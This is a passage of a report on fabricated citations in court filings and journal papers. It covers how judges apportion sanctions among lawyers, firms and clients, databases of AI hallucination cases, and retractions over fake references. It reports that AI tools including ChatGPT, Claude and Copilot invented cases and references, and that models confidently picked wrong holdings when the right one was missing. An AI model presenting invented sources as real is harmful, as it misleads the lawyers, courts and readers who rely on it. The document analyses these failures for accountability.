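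Magistrate Judge Peter Kang disagreed. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Response to Order to Show Cause by Attorney Webb* (2026), he fined the partner $1,001 and barred the firm from paying it for him. He also ordered four hours of training and had the partner send the order to every lawyer and paralegal in the firm. Kang could not use Rule 11 because this was a discovery dispute, so he relied on his inherent power and on the court's local rules, which incorporate California's professional conduct rules. He wrote that a supervising lawyer should at minimum read every pleading and check its citations. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) notes that fines primarily for failing to supervise appear to be rare.

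California's supervision rule makes supervisors responsible in two ways. They answer for a junior's violation if they know about it in time to limit the damage but do nothing. They must also make reasonable efforts to ensure that juniors follow the rules, and they can breach this duty without knowing that anything is wrong. The partner in *Hill* fell under this second duty, so his fine was for his own fault, not the associate's. Kang remained uneasy about the remedy because the partner had described conferences, courses and weekly training sessions, but no new procedure by which he himself would check the citations in briefs filed under his name.

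In *Cassata*, the supervisor and the drafter each paid $1,000. The drafter, who had joined the bar about a year earlier, said she had copied large parts of someone else's brief without checking it, and she denied using AI. Kevins did not believe her denial but held that it made no difference. The supervisor had admitted that he didn't "really know how to use any AI stuff", and he thought the firm had recently bought an AI research tool. Kevins concluded that he could not have properly supervised an associate who had access to that tool. By this reasoning, a partner who avoids AI may be more exposed to sanctions than one who has learned where it fails.

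She also faulted him for later revising, with another senior lawyer, the associate's letter of explanation to the court. The letter referred only to "citation inaccuracies" and left out the fact that two of the cases did not exist. The supervisor's $1,000 sanction covers both the missed check and the misleading explanation, and Kevins did not divide the amount between the two failures.

### Local counsel and the client

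Lawyers who are not members of a court's bar can usually appear there for a single case if they work with a local lawyer who is. Some courts expect the local lawyer to do real work, while others have treated the role as little more than a formality. *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, shows the risk of treating the role as a formality. Three briefs for the plaintiffs cited 15 non-existent cases and contained eight false quotations. The lead lawyer was from California. The Oregon lawyer had not signed the briefs and said he had only skimmed the first one, three days after it was filed.

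Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke ordered the two lawyers to pay the other side's legal fees of $94,704.38. The lead lawyer owed 85% and local counsel 15%, or $14,205.66. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$14K Sanction for Local Counsel's Not Meaningfully Supervising Out-of-Jurisdiction Counsel* (2026), a post on a blog run mostly by law professors, reproduces much of his reasoning. A local rule requires local counsel to "meaningfully participate" in the case. Clarke accepted that this does not ordinarily include checking the lead lawyer's citations, but held that it means more than lending a bar number and a signature. After an earlier mistake by the lead lawyer, he had warned the lawyers that local counsel should help keep the filings within the rules.

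The 15% can't be a share of the causal contribution, because calculating that share would require knowing whether local counsel's participation would have caught the fake cases. Clarke wrote that "we will never know what could have been prevented" if local counsel had taken part. He punished the failure to participate without deciding whether it had made a difference.

A Delaware case ended differently for local counsel. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a federal magistrate judge found in November 2026 that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over AI-generated authorities in a brief. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but not on local counsel, who said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility anyway. Both judges considered the local lawyer in their case at fault, but the Oregon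 lawyer had ignored a warning and decided months in advance to leave the briefs alone.

In *Couvrette*, evidence also suggested that the client had drafted the briefs. Clarke found that she had often represented herself in court and was likely the person who used AI to write them, according to Vaquill AI. Local counsel said it had never occurred to him that the lead lawyer might be putting his name on briefs the client had written, "but it seemed like that's what was happening", LexBlog reports. The lead lawyer has since told the court that he never used AI. Clarke could not fine the client for the false law under Rule 11, so he dismissed the plaintiffs' claims permanently. She may have lost the most, since she had been seeking $12 million, according to the ABA Journal.

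Other judges have made clients pay. *AI sanction cases archive* (2025), a blog that summarises sanction orders, lists a Mississippi case in which a client had to pay $1,000 and his former lawyer had to pay $4,000 over filings that contained fabrications and misrepresentations.

### When the firm answers too

Rule 11 makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless there are "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define. Judges often spare firms that can produce a written policy. In *Wadsworth*, Rankin took no action against the drafter's firm because it had trained staff not to use its AI platform the way the drafter did. The firm had since begun telling users, in a notice on the platform, to verify everything, and Rankin said he would probably have ordered something similar.

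A bankruptcy case involving the law firm Gordon Rees is an unusually clear example of a firm being accountable for an error without being at fault for it. One of the firm's lawyers filed a motion full of fabricated citations, then more filings with further errors. The firm accepted responsibility for its lawyers' conduct and paid the other parties' fees of $55,721.20 without contesting the amount. The Volokh Conspiracy's *One of the 100 Biggest American Law Firms Pays >$50K* reprints Judge Christopher Hawkins's finding that the firm had acted reasonably. The firm had adopted an AI policy in 2023, updated the policy before learning of the problem, and later made citation checks mandatory. Hawkins reprimanded the lawyer but did not sanction the firm.

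A Delaware judge also spared a firm and fined one of its lawyers $2,500, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes what appears to be the same case and adds that the lawyer chaired the firm's own AI subcommittee. The firm had trained more than 200 employees. The case suggests that a policy gives limited protection, since this lawyer was among those it should have protected best.

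Kevins was less satisfied with the firm's policy in *Cassata*. The handbook covered AI but not copying from other people's briefs, which the associate said she had done. Kevins ordered the firm to pay $8,000 of the other side's fees. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a larger award in *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, where the firm's share was almost five times the lawyer's. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, the decision-maker sanctioned two firms jointly but no individual lawyer. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research*, an Oklahoma case with 11 defective filings, two firms and three lawyers all paid something.

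| Case | Drafter or lead lawyer | Other lawyers | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wadsworth* | $3,000 | Two signers, $1,000 each | None |
| *Mattox* | $3,000 | $2,000 for the lawyer who referred the case, $1,000 for a managing partner | $23,423.90 in fees between two firms |
| *Cassata* | $1,000 | Supervisor, $1,000 | $8,000 in fees |
| *Couvrette* | $95,998.72, including a $15,500 fine | Local counsel, $14,205.66 | None |
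| *Jordan* | $10,000 | None reported | $49,500 in fees |
| *Lacey* | None | None | $31,100 between two firms |
| Gordon Rees | Reprimand | None reported | $55,721.20 in fees, paid voluntarily |

Courts have no standard ratio for dividing payments among lawyers. The drafter or lead lawyer paid as much as the supervisor in *Cassata*, three times as much as each co-signer in *Wadsworth*, and nearly seven times as much as local counsel in *Couvrette*. In *Mattox*, the lawyer who had referred the case neither drafted nor signed the filings but paid twice as much as the managing partner. Some of the difference arises because the payments include both fines and fee awards. A fine is supposed to punish and deter, and judges should choose the mildest one that will work. A fee award compensates the other side for its wasted time, so it grows with the hours that side's lawyers billed.

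### Opposing lawyers and judges who miss the error

A lawyer who answers an opposing brief without looking up its cases has also missed a check, although Rule 11 does not mention reading the other side's citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the California Court of Appeal fined a lawyer $10,000 for a frivolous appeal with fabricated quotations and citations. But it refused to award legal fees to the other side because its lawyers apparently had not noticed the fabrications until the court raised them.

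ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes several cases that followed. A Minnesota judge called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations and wrote that the court "should not be left as the last line of defense". The judge did not sanction the lawyer, because the lawyer had not cited any fake cases. Federal courts in Mississippi and Chicago have made similar criticisms. In the Pennsylvania case with two signers, the judge had already begun drafting an order about the false citations but waited to see whether the opposing lawyers would find them too.

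In a California dispute over custody of a dog, both sides and the judge missed the same error. One partner's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The other partner's lawyer replied without spotting them, then drafted a proposed order that relied on them, and the trial judge adopted it. When that lawyer's client appealed, the appeals court agreed that the judge had been wrong to rely on fake cases. It still rejected the client's argument because his own lawyer had put the cases in the proposed order, even though a model or person working for the other side had invented them.

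The decision-maker in *Lacey* nearly made the same mistake. He found the authorities two firms had cited persuasive, looked them up to learn more and discovered that they did not exist. According to the ABA Journal, he wrote that he had almost included them in a judicial order. Trial judges who adopt fake cases risk having a higher court overturn their decision, but they do not pay the fines that lawyers do.

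Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, calls it "somewhat of a slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own filings are accurate. April Dawson, a law professor who tracks these cases, replies that representing a client properly already includes reading the cases the other side relies on. Withholding fees, as in *Noland*, is a reasonable compromise because it gives opponents a reason to check citations without treating them as if they had vouched for them. Lawyers who do find false citations can receive large awards. In October 2026, a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

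### What lawyers do after the error comes to light

On November 24, 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had cited four non-existent cases in a suit against the city of Cleveland. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that after the city pointed out the false citations, a federal judge told her to supply copies of the cases or explain why she couldn't. She instead filed 1,395 pages of other case law. At a hearing she offered three different cases with similar names, and admitted only under questioning that she had used AI and could not find the originals. The judge fined her $7,500. The later suspension was based on both the false citations and her conduct in other client matters, one of which had led to a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her.

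Lawyers who promptly admit or correct a false citation sometimes avoid sanctions for it. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* describes an Oregon case, *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, in which a firm that had filed two AI-generated citations promptly admitted it and took corrective steps that satisfied the court. *Sanctions Imposed For Canceled Deposition But Not For Fake Case Citation* (Mealey's, 2026) reports a California case in which a lawyer promptly corrected her brief. The judge refused to sanction her for the citation but did sanction her for cancelling a deposition at the last minute.

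In *Couvrette*, the lead lawyer filed amended briefs that deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims those cases had supposedly supported. Clarke called this an attempted cover-up. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit suspended a lawyer from practising before it for six months and said the penalty was severe because he had repeatedly lacked candour. The court advised that there is "no upside to denying the use of generative AI."

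Lawyers who admit to a false citation can still face severe sanctions. Duane Morris' *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes a lawyer who admitted "without reservation" that his motion to approve a class settlement cited one non-existent case. The judge fined him only $250, but also struck the settlement motions, referred him to a disciplinary committee and found him inadequate to represent the class.

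Judges have good reason to punish concealment, which wastes more of everyone's time and may leave false law in the record. Two lawyers who cause the same error in the same way can therefore receive very different penalties if only one of them hides it. An investigator who used sanctions to measure how much each person contributed to an error would give too much weight to people who lied about errors and too little to people who made them and apologised.

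Oregon's Court of Appeals has set fines of $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law. Clarke used these amounts to arrive at the $15,500 fine in *Couvrette*. This formula counts the errors in a brief but doesn't divide responsibility for any one of them. The Oregon court departed from it in a later case, where the formula gave at least $16,500 but the court capped the fine at $10,000, partly because the lawyer had explained the errors in detail and changed his office's procedures. Clarke also worried that if lawyers knew the fine in advance, they might decide that the time saved on research was worth $500 per fake case, which is one reason he added the other side's fees.

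### Arguments about making the signer responsible

The main advantage of blaming the signer is that a judge can do it without reconstructing the draft's history. Kang had earlier sanctioned the associate in *Hill v. Workday* (2025) without knowing where the fake citation came from, because it was clear that nobody had tried to read the case. The signer is also well placed to prevent the harm, as the last lawyer who must approve the document before the court and the other side spend time on it.

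Under Rule 11, each signer owes the whole duty to check a brief and cannot delegate it, so two signers cannot use their reliance on each other as an excuse. Responsibility is not divided among them, as it is with Shapley shares. If a third person signs without reading the brief, the first two remain as responsible as before, and the judge can fine the third as well.

Critics can reply that the signer is often just the person nearest the failure, as the pilots were in Elish's account of Flight 447. *Wadsworth* supports them. The platform that supplied the eight fake decisions appears to have belonged to the drafter's own firm, so the firm controlled its design as well as its training. The firm could have made the software look up each citation in a legal database before displaying it. Instead it added a notice telling users to verify the output, and the court counted that in the firm's favour.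 A notice may make users more careful, but it also makes it easier to blame a user who fails to check.

The managing partner in *Hill* said that a sales representative had told him there was "no way" his firm's AI research tool could hallucinate, although he had also read the maker's disclaimer. The Law Reporters' *US Judge Rules Senior Lawyers Liable for AI-related Errors by Junior Staff* (2026) reports that the maker, Thomson Reuters, denied that its tools had produced the citation and said that responsibility for the work "has always rested with the lawyer". Rule 11 applies to people who present papers to a court, so anyone who wants to hold a tool's maker responsible has to bring a separate lawsuit.

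Lawyers have also blamed a lack of time. The Gordon Rees lawyer said she had taken on an unfamiliar kind of case for a friend and did not have time to learn it. An Indiana lawyer said he'd had no time to review a paralegal's draft carefully, and the court sanctioned him anyway. Judges are right that a lawyer who has no time to check a filing can ask for an extension or refuse to sign. But this is easier for a partner, who controls the schedule, than for an associate, who has to follow it.

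Defenders of the current approach can point out that judges have begun to consider more than who signed the filing. The judge in *Mattox* asked whether the firm had safeguards, and wrote that a firm's silence on AI "does not immunize it; it implicates it". In May 2026 a federal judge in Maine imposed no fine but ordered a lawyer to create "clear procedures" at her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). Orders like that address the process that let the error through more directly than a $1,000 fine does. They are more useful when they specify who will check each citation and when, because the AI rules already in place at the firms in *Wadsworth* and *Cassata* did not keep fake cases out of their filings.

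The signer rule also gives firms a reason to change who signs. Rankin advised lawyers not to sign if they had not made a reasonable inquiry. If firms followed this advice, a brief that now has three signatures might have one, and the lawyer who signed would know that nobody else was going to look up the cases.

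## Court findings on where a false citation came from

Judges seldom need to find out where a false citation came from, because a signer who didn't check it is at fault either way. On December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which one brief cited two non-existent cases. The lawyer admitted that she hadn't checked the citations properly and couldn't explain how they got there, but said she hadn't used generative AI to write that part of the brief. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the court struck the citations and the arguments attached to them, referred her to its disciplinary counsel, and did not decide where the citations came from.

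### How often a decision names the tool

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material. He started it in April 2025 because he could find little data on the problem, and by November 23, 2026 he had identified 2,334 cases, as Robert reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Charlotin writes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that a decision qualifies if the court discusses AI use more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. He makes some exceptions for decisions in which AI use was only alleged.

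Each entry has a field for the AI tool, and the most common value is "Implied". That label can be based on very little evidence. For example, in *Nash v Director of Public Prosecutions*, an Australian appeal from 2023, the court found that a man representing himself had cited fictitious authorities. It said only that he might have had help, "perhaps, from an artificial intelligence program such as Chat GPT".

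Vaquill downloaded the database on October 12, 2026 and counted 587 American entries involving a lawyer. The tool was listed as "Implied" in 321 of them and "Unidentified" in another 145, together 79% of the entries. Only 117 entries, or 20%, gave the tool's name.

An earlier Stanford study, Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (October 2025), found a somewhat higher share, with a tool identified in 34 of 114 cases. Pfefferkorn took the database's American entries for lawyers, federal defenders and paralegals, and removed one duplicate and two cases that really involved people representing themselves. The remaining decisions ran from June 2023 to early October 2025. She read the court orders to see who had filed the false material, and checked court dockets and firm websites for what the orders left out. Some cases involved several tools. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of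 the 34, Westlaw's AI tools in six, Claude in five, Microsoft Copilot in four, and Google Gemini and LexisNexis's tools in three each.

| Sample | Cases | Tool named |
|---|---|---|
| US lawyers, June 2023 to October 2025 (Pfefferkorn) | 114 | 34 (30%) |
| US lawyers, up to October 2026 (Vaquill) | 587 | 117 (20%) |
| All filers in several countries, January 9–23, 2026 (Charlotin) | 50 | 3 (6%) |

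The last row comes from a single page of 50 entries, more than half of them about people without lawyers. The courts' responses may explain why so few of these entries name a tool. Charlotin records a warning in 21 of them, and a judge who only means to warn someone has little reason to ask which program they used. In four others, the judge had ordered the filer to explain the citations, so the explanation may have come after the entry was written.

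The tool column is only a rough guide to how often courts establish the origin step. Even when a tool is named, a person may have introduced the error by changing its output. A court can also learn that AI produced a citation without learning which product it was. *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing* (Loudon, 2026) describes a New York appeal in which a lawyer said he believed the non-existent cases came from the AI-assisted part of his research, but couldn't recall which tool he had used. The court could still sanction them without knowing the tool, and ordered him to pay $8,000 and his firm $2,500. Other firms can't learn from the decision which tool to avoid.

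### Explanations that courts doubted or left untested

Nine months before *Smith*, the Nebraska Supreme Court considered a brief containing at least 20 fictitious or inaccurate citations. It found that the lawyer's explanations "lack credibility" (Mealey's, *Nebraska High Court Sanctions Lawyer*, 2026), but called the brief only "potentially AI-generated" (Nebraska Public Media, *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline*, 2026). The court could reject the lawyer's account without deciding where the citations came from, because it held that a lawyer's duties are the same "whether using AI or not" (quoted in Legal AI Governance, *Prososki v. Regan*).

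In *Superb Motors v. Deo*, counsel blamed malware. Testing such an explanation would require examining the lawyer's computer, whereas anyone with a case-law database can find out in minutes that a decision doesn't exist.

A lawyer's untested explanation for a false citation can hurt people who had no part in the error. In a 2023 Colorado case, *People v. Crabill*, a lawyer discovered the problem with his citations before a hearing, did not tell the judge, and falsely blamed a legal intern. The disciplinary judge suspended him for a year and a day, with all but 90 days stayed during probation. The falsehood came out in that case, but a court that never asks where a false citation came from has no opportunity to clear someone who was wrongly blamed.

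In an English case from October 2026, the best available account of where the false citation came from is in a newspaper. A senior prosecutor had recorded her decision to keep prosecuting a boy for something he allegedly did when he was 11. The record relied three times on *R v J*, a supposed 2024 ruling that did not exist. A chief prosecutor confirmed her decision to prosecute six days later. The boy's lawyers discovered the false citation only after the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) disclosed the record in October.

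The prosecutor said she had meant to cite *R v JTB*, a 2009 House of Lords decision. The boy's lawyers argued that this decision did not contain the legal propositions she had cited the false case for. If they were right, she had not simply written down the wrong name. The High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the question was whether the principles in the record were correct, whatever case they came from. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) notes that the judges did not say how the citation got into the record.

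Five days after the judgment, the *Guardian* reported its understanding that the fictional case came from an AI summary in a web search. The CPS said publicly that the error came from "conducting legal research using the internet". Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) distinguishes the two accounts and notes that the judgment never mentions AI. The newspaper's explanation is plausible and fits what the CPS has admitted, but no court has tested it.

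### Cases in which the steps are known

An order of May 18, 2026 describes how a clerk caught false quotations, and the lawyer then asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The failure came at the correction, which needed a new check because the model could introduce new errors while removing the old ones.

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a copyright suit by music publishers, an expert witness for Anthropic cited a journal article with the wrong title and authors. In May 2025, one of the company's outside lawyers told the court that she had given Claude a link to the real article and asked for a properly formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors, and the law firm's manual check missed the errors.

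This is the clerical kind of error that Rao and Callison-Burch measured in bibliographic entries. The account came from the side that had made the mistake, but anyone could confirm it by following the link to a real article and comparing the details. If the model had also changed the link, the citation would have looked entirely invented. Pfefferkorn's sample excludes this case because she selected lawyers and their staff, and the database lists it under experts.

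### Errors from legal research products

Lawyers can get false citations from products made for their profession as well as from chatbots. Among the 117 entries that name a tool, Vaquill counts roughly 30 to 40 that mention such a product and about 57 that mention ChatGPT or another GPT model. These figures don't show which kind of tool is more reliable, because nobody knows how many filings each was used for.

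In *Gharavi v. Google*, decided in California in January 2026, the source of a false citation seems to have helped the filer, which is rare. A declaration cited a Wisconsin criminal case that did not exist. According to Charlotin's summary, the court attributed the error to reliance on Bloomberg Law, a commercial research service, and refused sanctions because the conduct was neither reckless nor in bad faith. The source of an error is good evidence about a lawyer's state of mind, but it would help less under Rule 11's objective test, because the lawyer would still have to show that relying on the service was a reasonable inquiry.

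Other courts have been less forgiving of lawyers who trusted a legal brand. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a research assistant from the company that owns Westlaw. According to Vaquill, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, warned in April 2026 that a new tool from a company lawyers trust can still produce errors. Another appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian*. She had listed the research services Casetext and vLex among her sources, but the court did not determine where the errors had come from.

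Even a finding that a particular product was responsible would not show where in the product the error arose. Many of these products search a legal database and pass the results to a language model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, and the error could have entered at either stage. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such systems. The tools they tested included products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, some of which vendors had marketed as free of hallucinations. Products and models have changed since, so the rates may have too. According to Pacifici (2026), in *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, Charlotin also records how vendors' claims about hallucinations change over time.

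An experiment in *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) suggests what may happen when the search misses the right case. Demir gave six general-purpose language models passages from court opinions and had them choose which of five holdings (the legal rulings of earlier cases) each opinion was citing. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with one from another case and added a sixth option for "none of these". The models still chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of the altered questions. A lawyer reading such an answer would see a real case, described confidently, and no sign that the right one had been missing.

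Citing a real authority for something it does not support is a common error in court. Demir counts 933 matters with this error in Charlotin's database, 42% of the 2,203 listed at the time. These errors are harder to trace than invented cases. Lawyers have always overstated what cases hold, so a misdescribed holding is weak evidence that a model wrote the sentence.

### What a court gains and loses by leaving the origin open

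A court that leaves the origin of a false citation undecided saves time and avoids inferring AI use from the citation alone, which would sometimes be wrong. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, point to a federal court filing from 2009 that discusses a made-up citation, more than a decade before ChatGPT. Their citation checker also found errors in briefs that lawyers wrote before language models were available.

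The form of an error may suggest where it came from, but it rarely proves it. When Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT models to draft legal documents, one model produced a citation that combined the name *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* with the volume and page number of *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* An associate copying from the wrong line of a list could make the same error.

A court that doesn't establish where a false citation came from loses information that would help prevent the next error. A firm whose associate accepted a chatbot's invented case needs a different correction from a firm whose formatting tool alters real citations after the last check. The Ninth Circuit treats the source as generally irrelevant to whether a lawyer broke the rules, but it tells lawyers who discover an error to alert the court at once and "disclose its source". The source may be no defence, but the judge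 and the other side still need to know it to work out what else in the filing might be wrong.

People outside the case lose information too. Other customers of a faulty product get no warning, and a client who wants to sue its maker has no court finding about what the product did.

Others may also guess where a false citation came from. A tracker run by the company Axis Intelligence included *State v. Smith* among 48 documented AI incidents and listed generative AI as the system involved. Its published rules exclude judgments that don't establish the source of a false citation, and its entry accurately included the lawyer's denial. Newsroom America could not determine whether software or an editor had made the mistake. Anyone who tallied the entries without reading them would have counted *Smith* as a confirmed AI failure.

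Most false citations don't warrant a full forensic inquiry. But judges could ask the lawyers who signed the filing to state in writing which tools they used, at which steps, and who checked the output, and could record "unknown" when nobody can say. The answers might be self-serving, and some would be false, but they would still commit the lawyer to an account that others could check against saved drafts or chat logs, where the law allows access.

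### Which errors reach the database

Vaquill's 79% describes the decisions that Charlotin found and included, which may differ from false citations in general. Before a case can enter the database, someone has to notice the error, a court has to write about it, and Charlotin has to find the decision. Errors that a firm catches before filing are therefore left out. Charlotin relies on referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and says that his coverage of the United States is especially strong because its court records are easier to get. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 "suspected and confirmed" cases in October. Lee told the *Guardian* that this might be the "tip of the iceberg", since many lower-court decisions are never published.

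The database includes a decision only if the court discusses AI, so it leaves out cases where a judge attributes a false citation to a typing mistake and never mentions AI. It therefore can't be used to measure what share of false citations comes from AI. In many of the "Implied" entries, the false citation may itself be the main evidence that anyone used AI, so citing those entries as proof that AI causes most false citations would be circular.

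Courts do not always establish that there was an error. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the judge did not determine whether the brief contained hallucinations. Charlotin ran the brief through PelAIkan, a citation checker he developed, which flagged at least two. A checker can show that a cited case doesn't exist, but not who or what invented it.

Trends are hard to judge for similar reasons. Vaquill counts 14 American entries involving lawyers for 2024 and 207 for 2025, but Charlotin only began collecting in April 2025 and may have missed some older cases. His worldwide count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and had reached 117 for the fourth quarter by November 23. He attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools.

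That may be right, although Liu and colleagues found no steady improvement among the ChatGPT models available up to late 2025. On the same 92 drafting prompts, GPT-5.1 invented or mismatched 6.57% of its citations, compared with 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Newer models may do better, but lawyers may also be checking more carefully, or judges may have stopped writing about routine cases, and recent decisions take time to find. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know which model produced each citation, but four in five of the American lawyer entries don't even name the product.

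## Retracted papers: how journals explain fabricated references

When a paper turns out to cite work that does not exist, the journal's editors ask the authors how the references got there, a question judges usually leave open. If the editors *retract* the paper, they leave it online, mark it as unreliable and publish a notice giving the reason.

### Who investigates a suspect paper

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidelines most large publishers follow, expects a journal to raise its concerns with the authors first. If their answer is unsatisfactory, the journal can ask their university or employer to investigate. A university can interview people, ask for drafts and discipline staff, whereas a journal can do little more than correct or retract the paper. Under COPE's guidelines, a retraction notice should state who is retracting the paper and why, in neutral language,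 because retraction is meant to correct the literature, not to punish anyone.

Readers cannot always learn from a retraction notice who investigated. *What do retraction notices reveal about institutional investigations* compares notices from before and after COPE introduced its retraction guidelines in 2009. The later notices more often mentioned an investigation by the journal. Notices in the social sciences and humanities mentioned a university's investigation more often than those in the natural sciences. The study suggests that COPE make this disclosure compulsory, which would help readers judge how far to trust an explanation.

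Even a detailed retraction notice can leave it unclear where fabricated references came from. In July 2026 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted an article on the Enhanced Games, a sports event that allows doping, after another journal published a critique of its references. Information for Practice's *Retraction* (2026) reprints much of the notice. The author claimed to have written the text and to have used generative AI only to "understand referenced sources". That might explain errors in describing real sources, but it doesn't explain how nonexistent ones got into the list. The journal retracted the article anyway, called the undeclared use of AI a form of misrepresentation, and said it would inform the author's organisation. Doing so may not achieve much, since the author claimed to work for the French anti-doping agency, and a colleague quoted in Leiter's *Journal of Medical Ethics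 retracts article with fake AI-generated references* (2026) apparently found no trace of such a person on its website.

### Why an AI tool cannot be an author

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets the authorship rules that many medical journals use. An author must have contributed substantially to the work, helped to write or revise it, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all of it. Since 2023 the ICMJE has said that chatbots cannot be authors because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy and integrity. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) takes the same position. Both hold the human authors responsible for anything an AI tool contributed.

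Springer Nature's policy bars authors from crediting a language model as an author and requires them to disclose any use of one beyond basic copy editing, according to The Star's *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025). Wiley's policy makes authors responsible for the accuracy of whatever a tool gives them, including references.

These rules work somewhat like a lawyer's signature on a brief, but the ICMJE's wording is more careful about fault. Under its last condition, each author agrees to ensure that someone investigates and resolves any question about the work. A statistician who helps the journal find out what went wrong has met that commitment, even if a colleague invented the references.

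### PubMed numbers turned into false references

On July 6, 2026, *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, retracted a commentary by two Israeli researchers on immune tissue around the ageing brain. 李 and 梅 (2026) summarise the retraction notice in *谁的锅* ("Whose Fault?"). The editors found citations they could not verify. The researchers then admitted that they had used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed identifiers, the numbers a US government database assigns to biomedical papers, into formatted references and had not checked the result before submission. Most of the dozen or so references matched nothing in public databases.

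The explanation is plausible because a PubMed number contains no information about a paper's title or authors, so a model that doesn't look it up has to guess. Models have similar trouble going from a paper to its identifier. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research tool, notes that in Rao and Callison-Burch's test of BibTeX entries, models got the DOI, another kind of identifier, wrong more often than any other field. Ordinary reference software doesn't need to guess, because it converts a PubMed number by retrieving the record.

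This account is also unusually easy to test. If the authors kept their list of identifiers, anyone could look up the numbers and see which papers the authors meant to cite. There would then be evidence for the origin step besides an admission.

The two authors' commentary was retracted, although the journal had also failed to notice before publication that most of its references led to no source. The authors had also made the commentary's figure with generative AI, which *PNAS* allows only when the software is itself the subject of the research.

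### Editors who could not explain their own references

In May 2026 the two editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* and their deputy published an editorial about attacks on academic freedom. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026) reports that at least nine of the editorial's 31 references were to non-existent articles or had the wrong journal or authors. Some credited real scholars with articles they had not written. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked the three for more details to verify the references. It retracted the editorial on November 12 because their replies did not address its concerns, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026).

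Nobody has established where the fabricated references in this case came from. Attributing invented articles to real scholars is typical of language models, but that is weak evidence that these authors used one. The publisher, like the court in *State v. Smith*, could act without knowing the origin.

The missed check is easier to identify. Editors are supposed to stop papers with false references, but here the editors were also the authors. An editor who overlooks a false reference while writing an article is likely to overlook it again while approving it. The publisher was the next check, and it acted only after publication.

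### A student and a supervisor in Hong Kong

The evidence is better in the third case because a university investigated it. *Forty years of fertility transition in Hong Kong* (Bai, Yip and colleagues, 2025), which had six authors, examined why the city's birth rate had fallen. The journal accepted the paper on September 11, 2025, one day after the date of the revised version.

Someone then alleged on social media that AI had hallucinated many of the references. The Star reports that at least 20 of the 61 appeared not to exist. Paul Yip was the corresponding author, who deals with the journal on behalf of the others. He said that the lead author, his doctoral student, had used AI to help with the references and had not verified them. The other four authors had given advice and helped with the data analysis.

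The journal's editorial office first described the problem as "some mismatches and inaccuracies", said the core conclusion was unaffected, and promised a correction. In an editor's note dated November 14, the journal said it was investigating under COPE's guidelines, according to The Standard's *HKU PhD students paper under investigation over suspected AI generated references*. It retracted the paper on December 15.

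Two days later the University of Hong Kong announced that its investigation had confirmed that the paper cited non-existent, AI-generated publications, which the student had not disclosed. RTHK's *HKU confirms fake AI citations in research paper* (2025) reports that Yip stepped down as associate dean and left the research committees of his faculty and the university. The student faced disciplinary proceedings. Ngo's *Top-11 global university professor resigns after AI-generated fake citations found* (2025) adds that Springer Nature acknowledged in the retraction note that the editorial office had overlooked checking the references.

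The student, the supervisor and the editorial office had all missed a check, but the reported penalties fell on the first two. Yip was accountable because of his position, but there is a better reason to find him at fault. One of the false references listed him as an author, so he could have spotted it by reading the list, without searching a database.

### A sole author and a manipulated review

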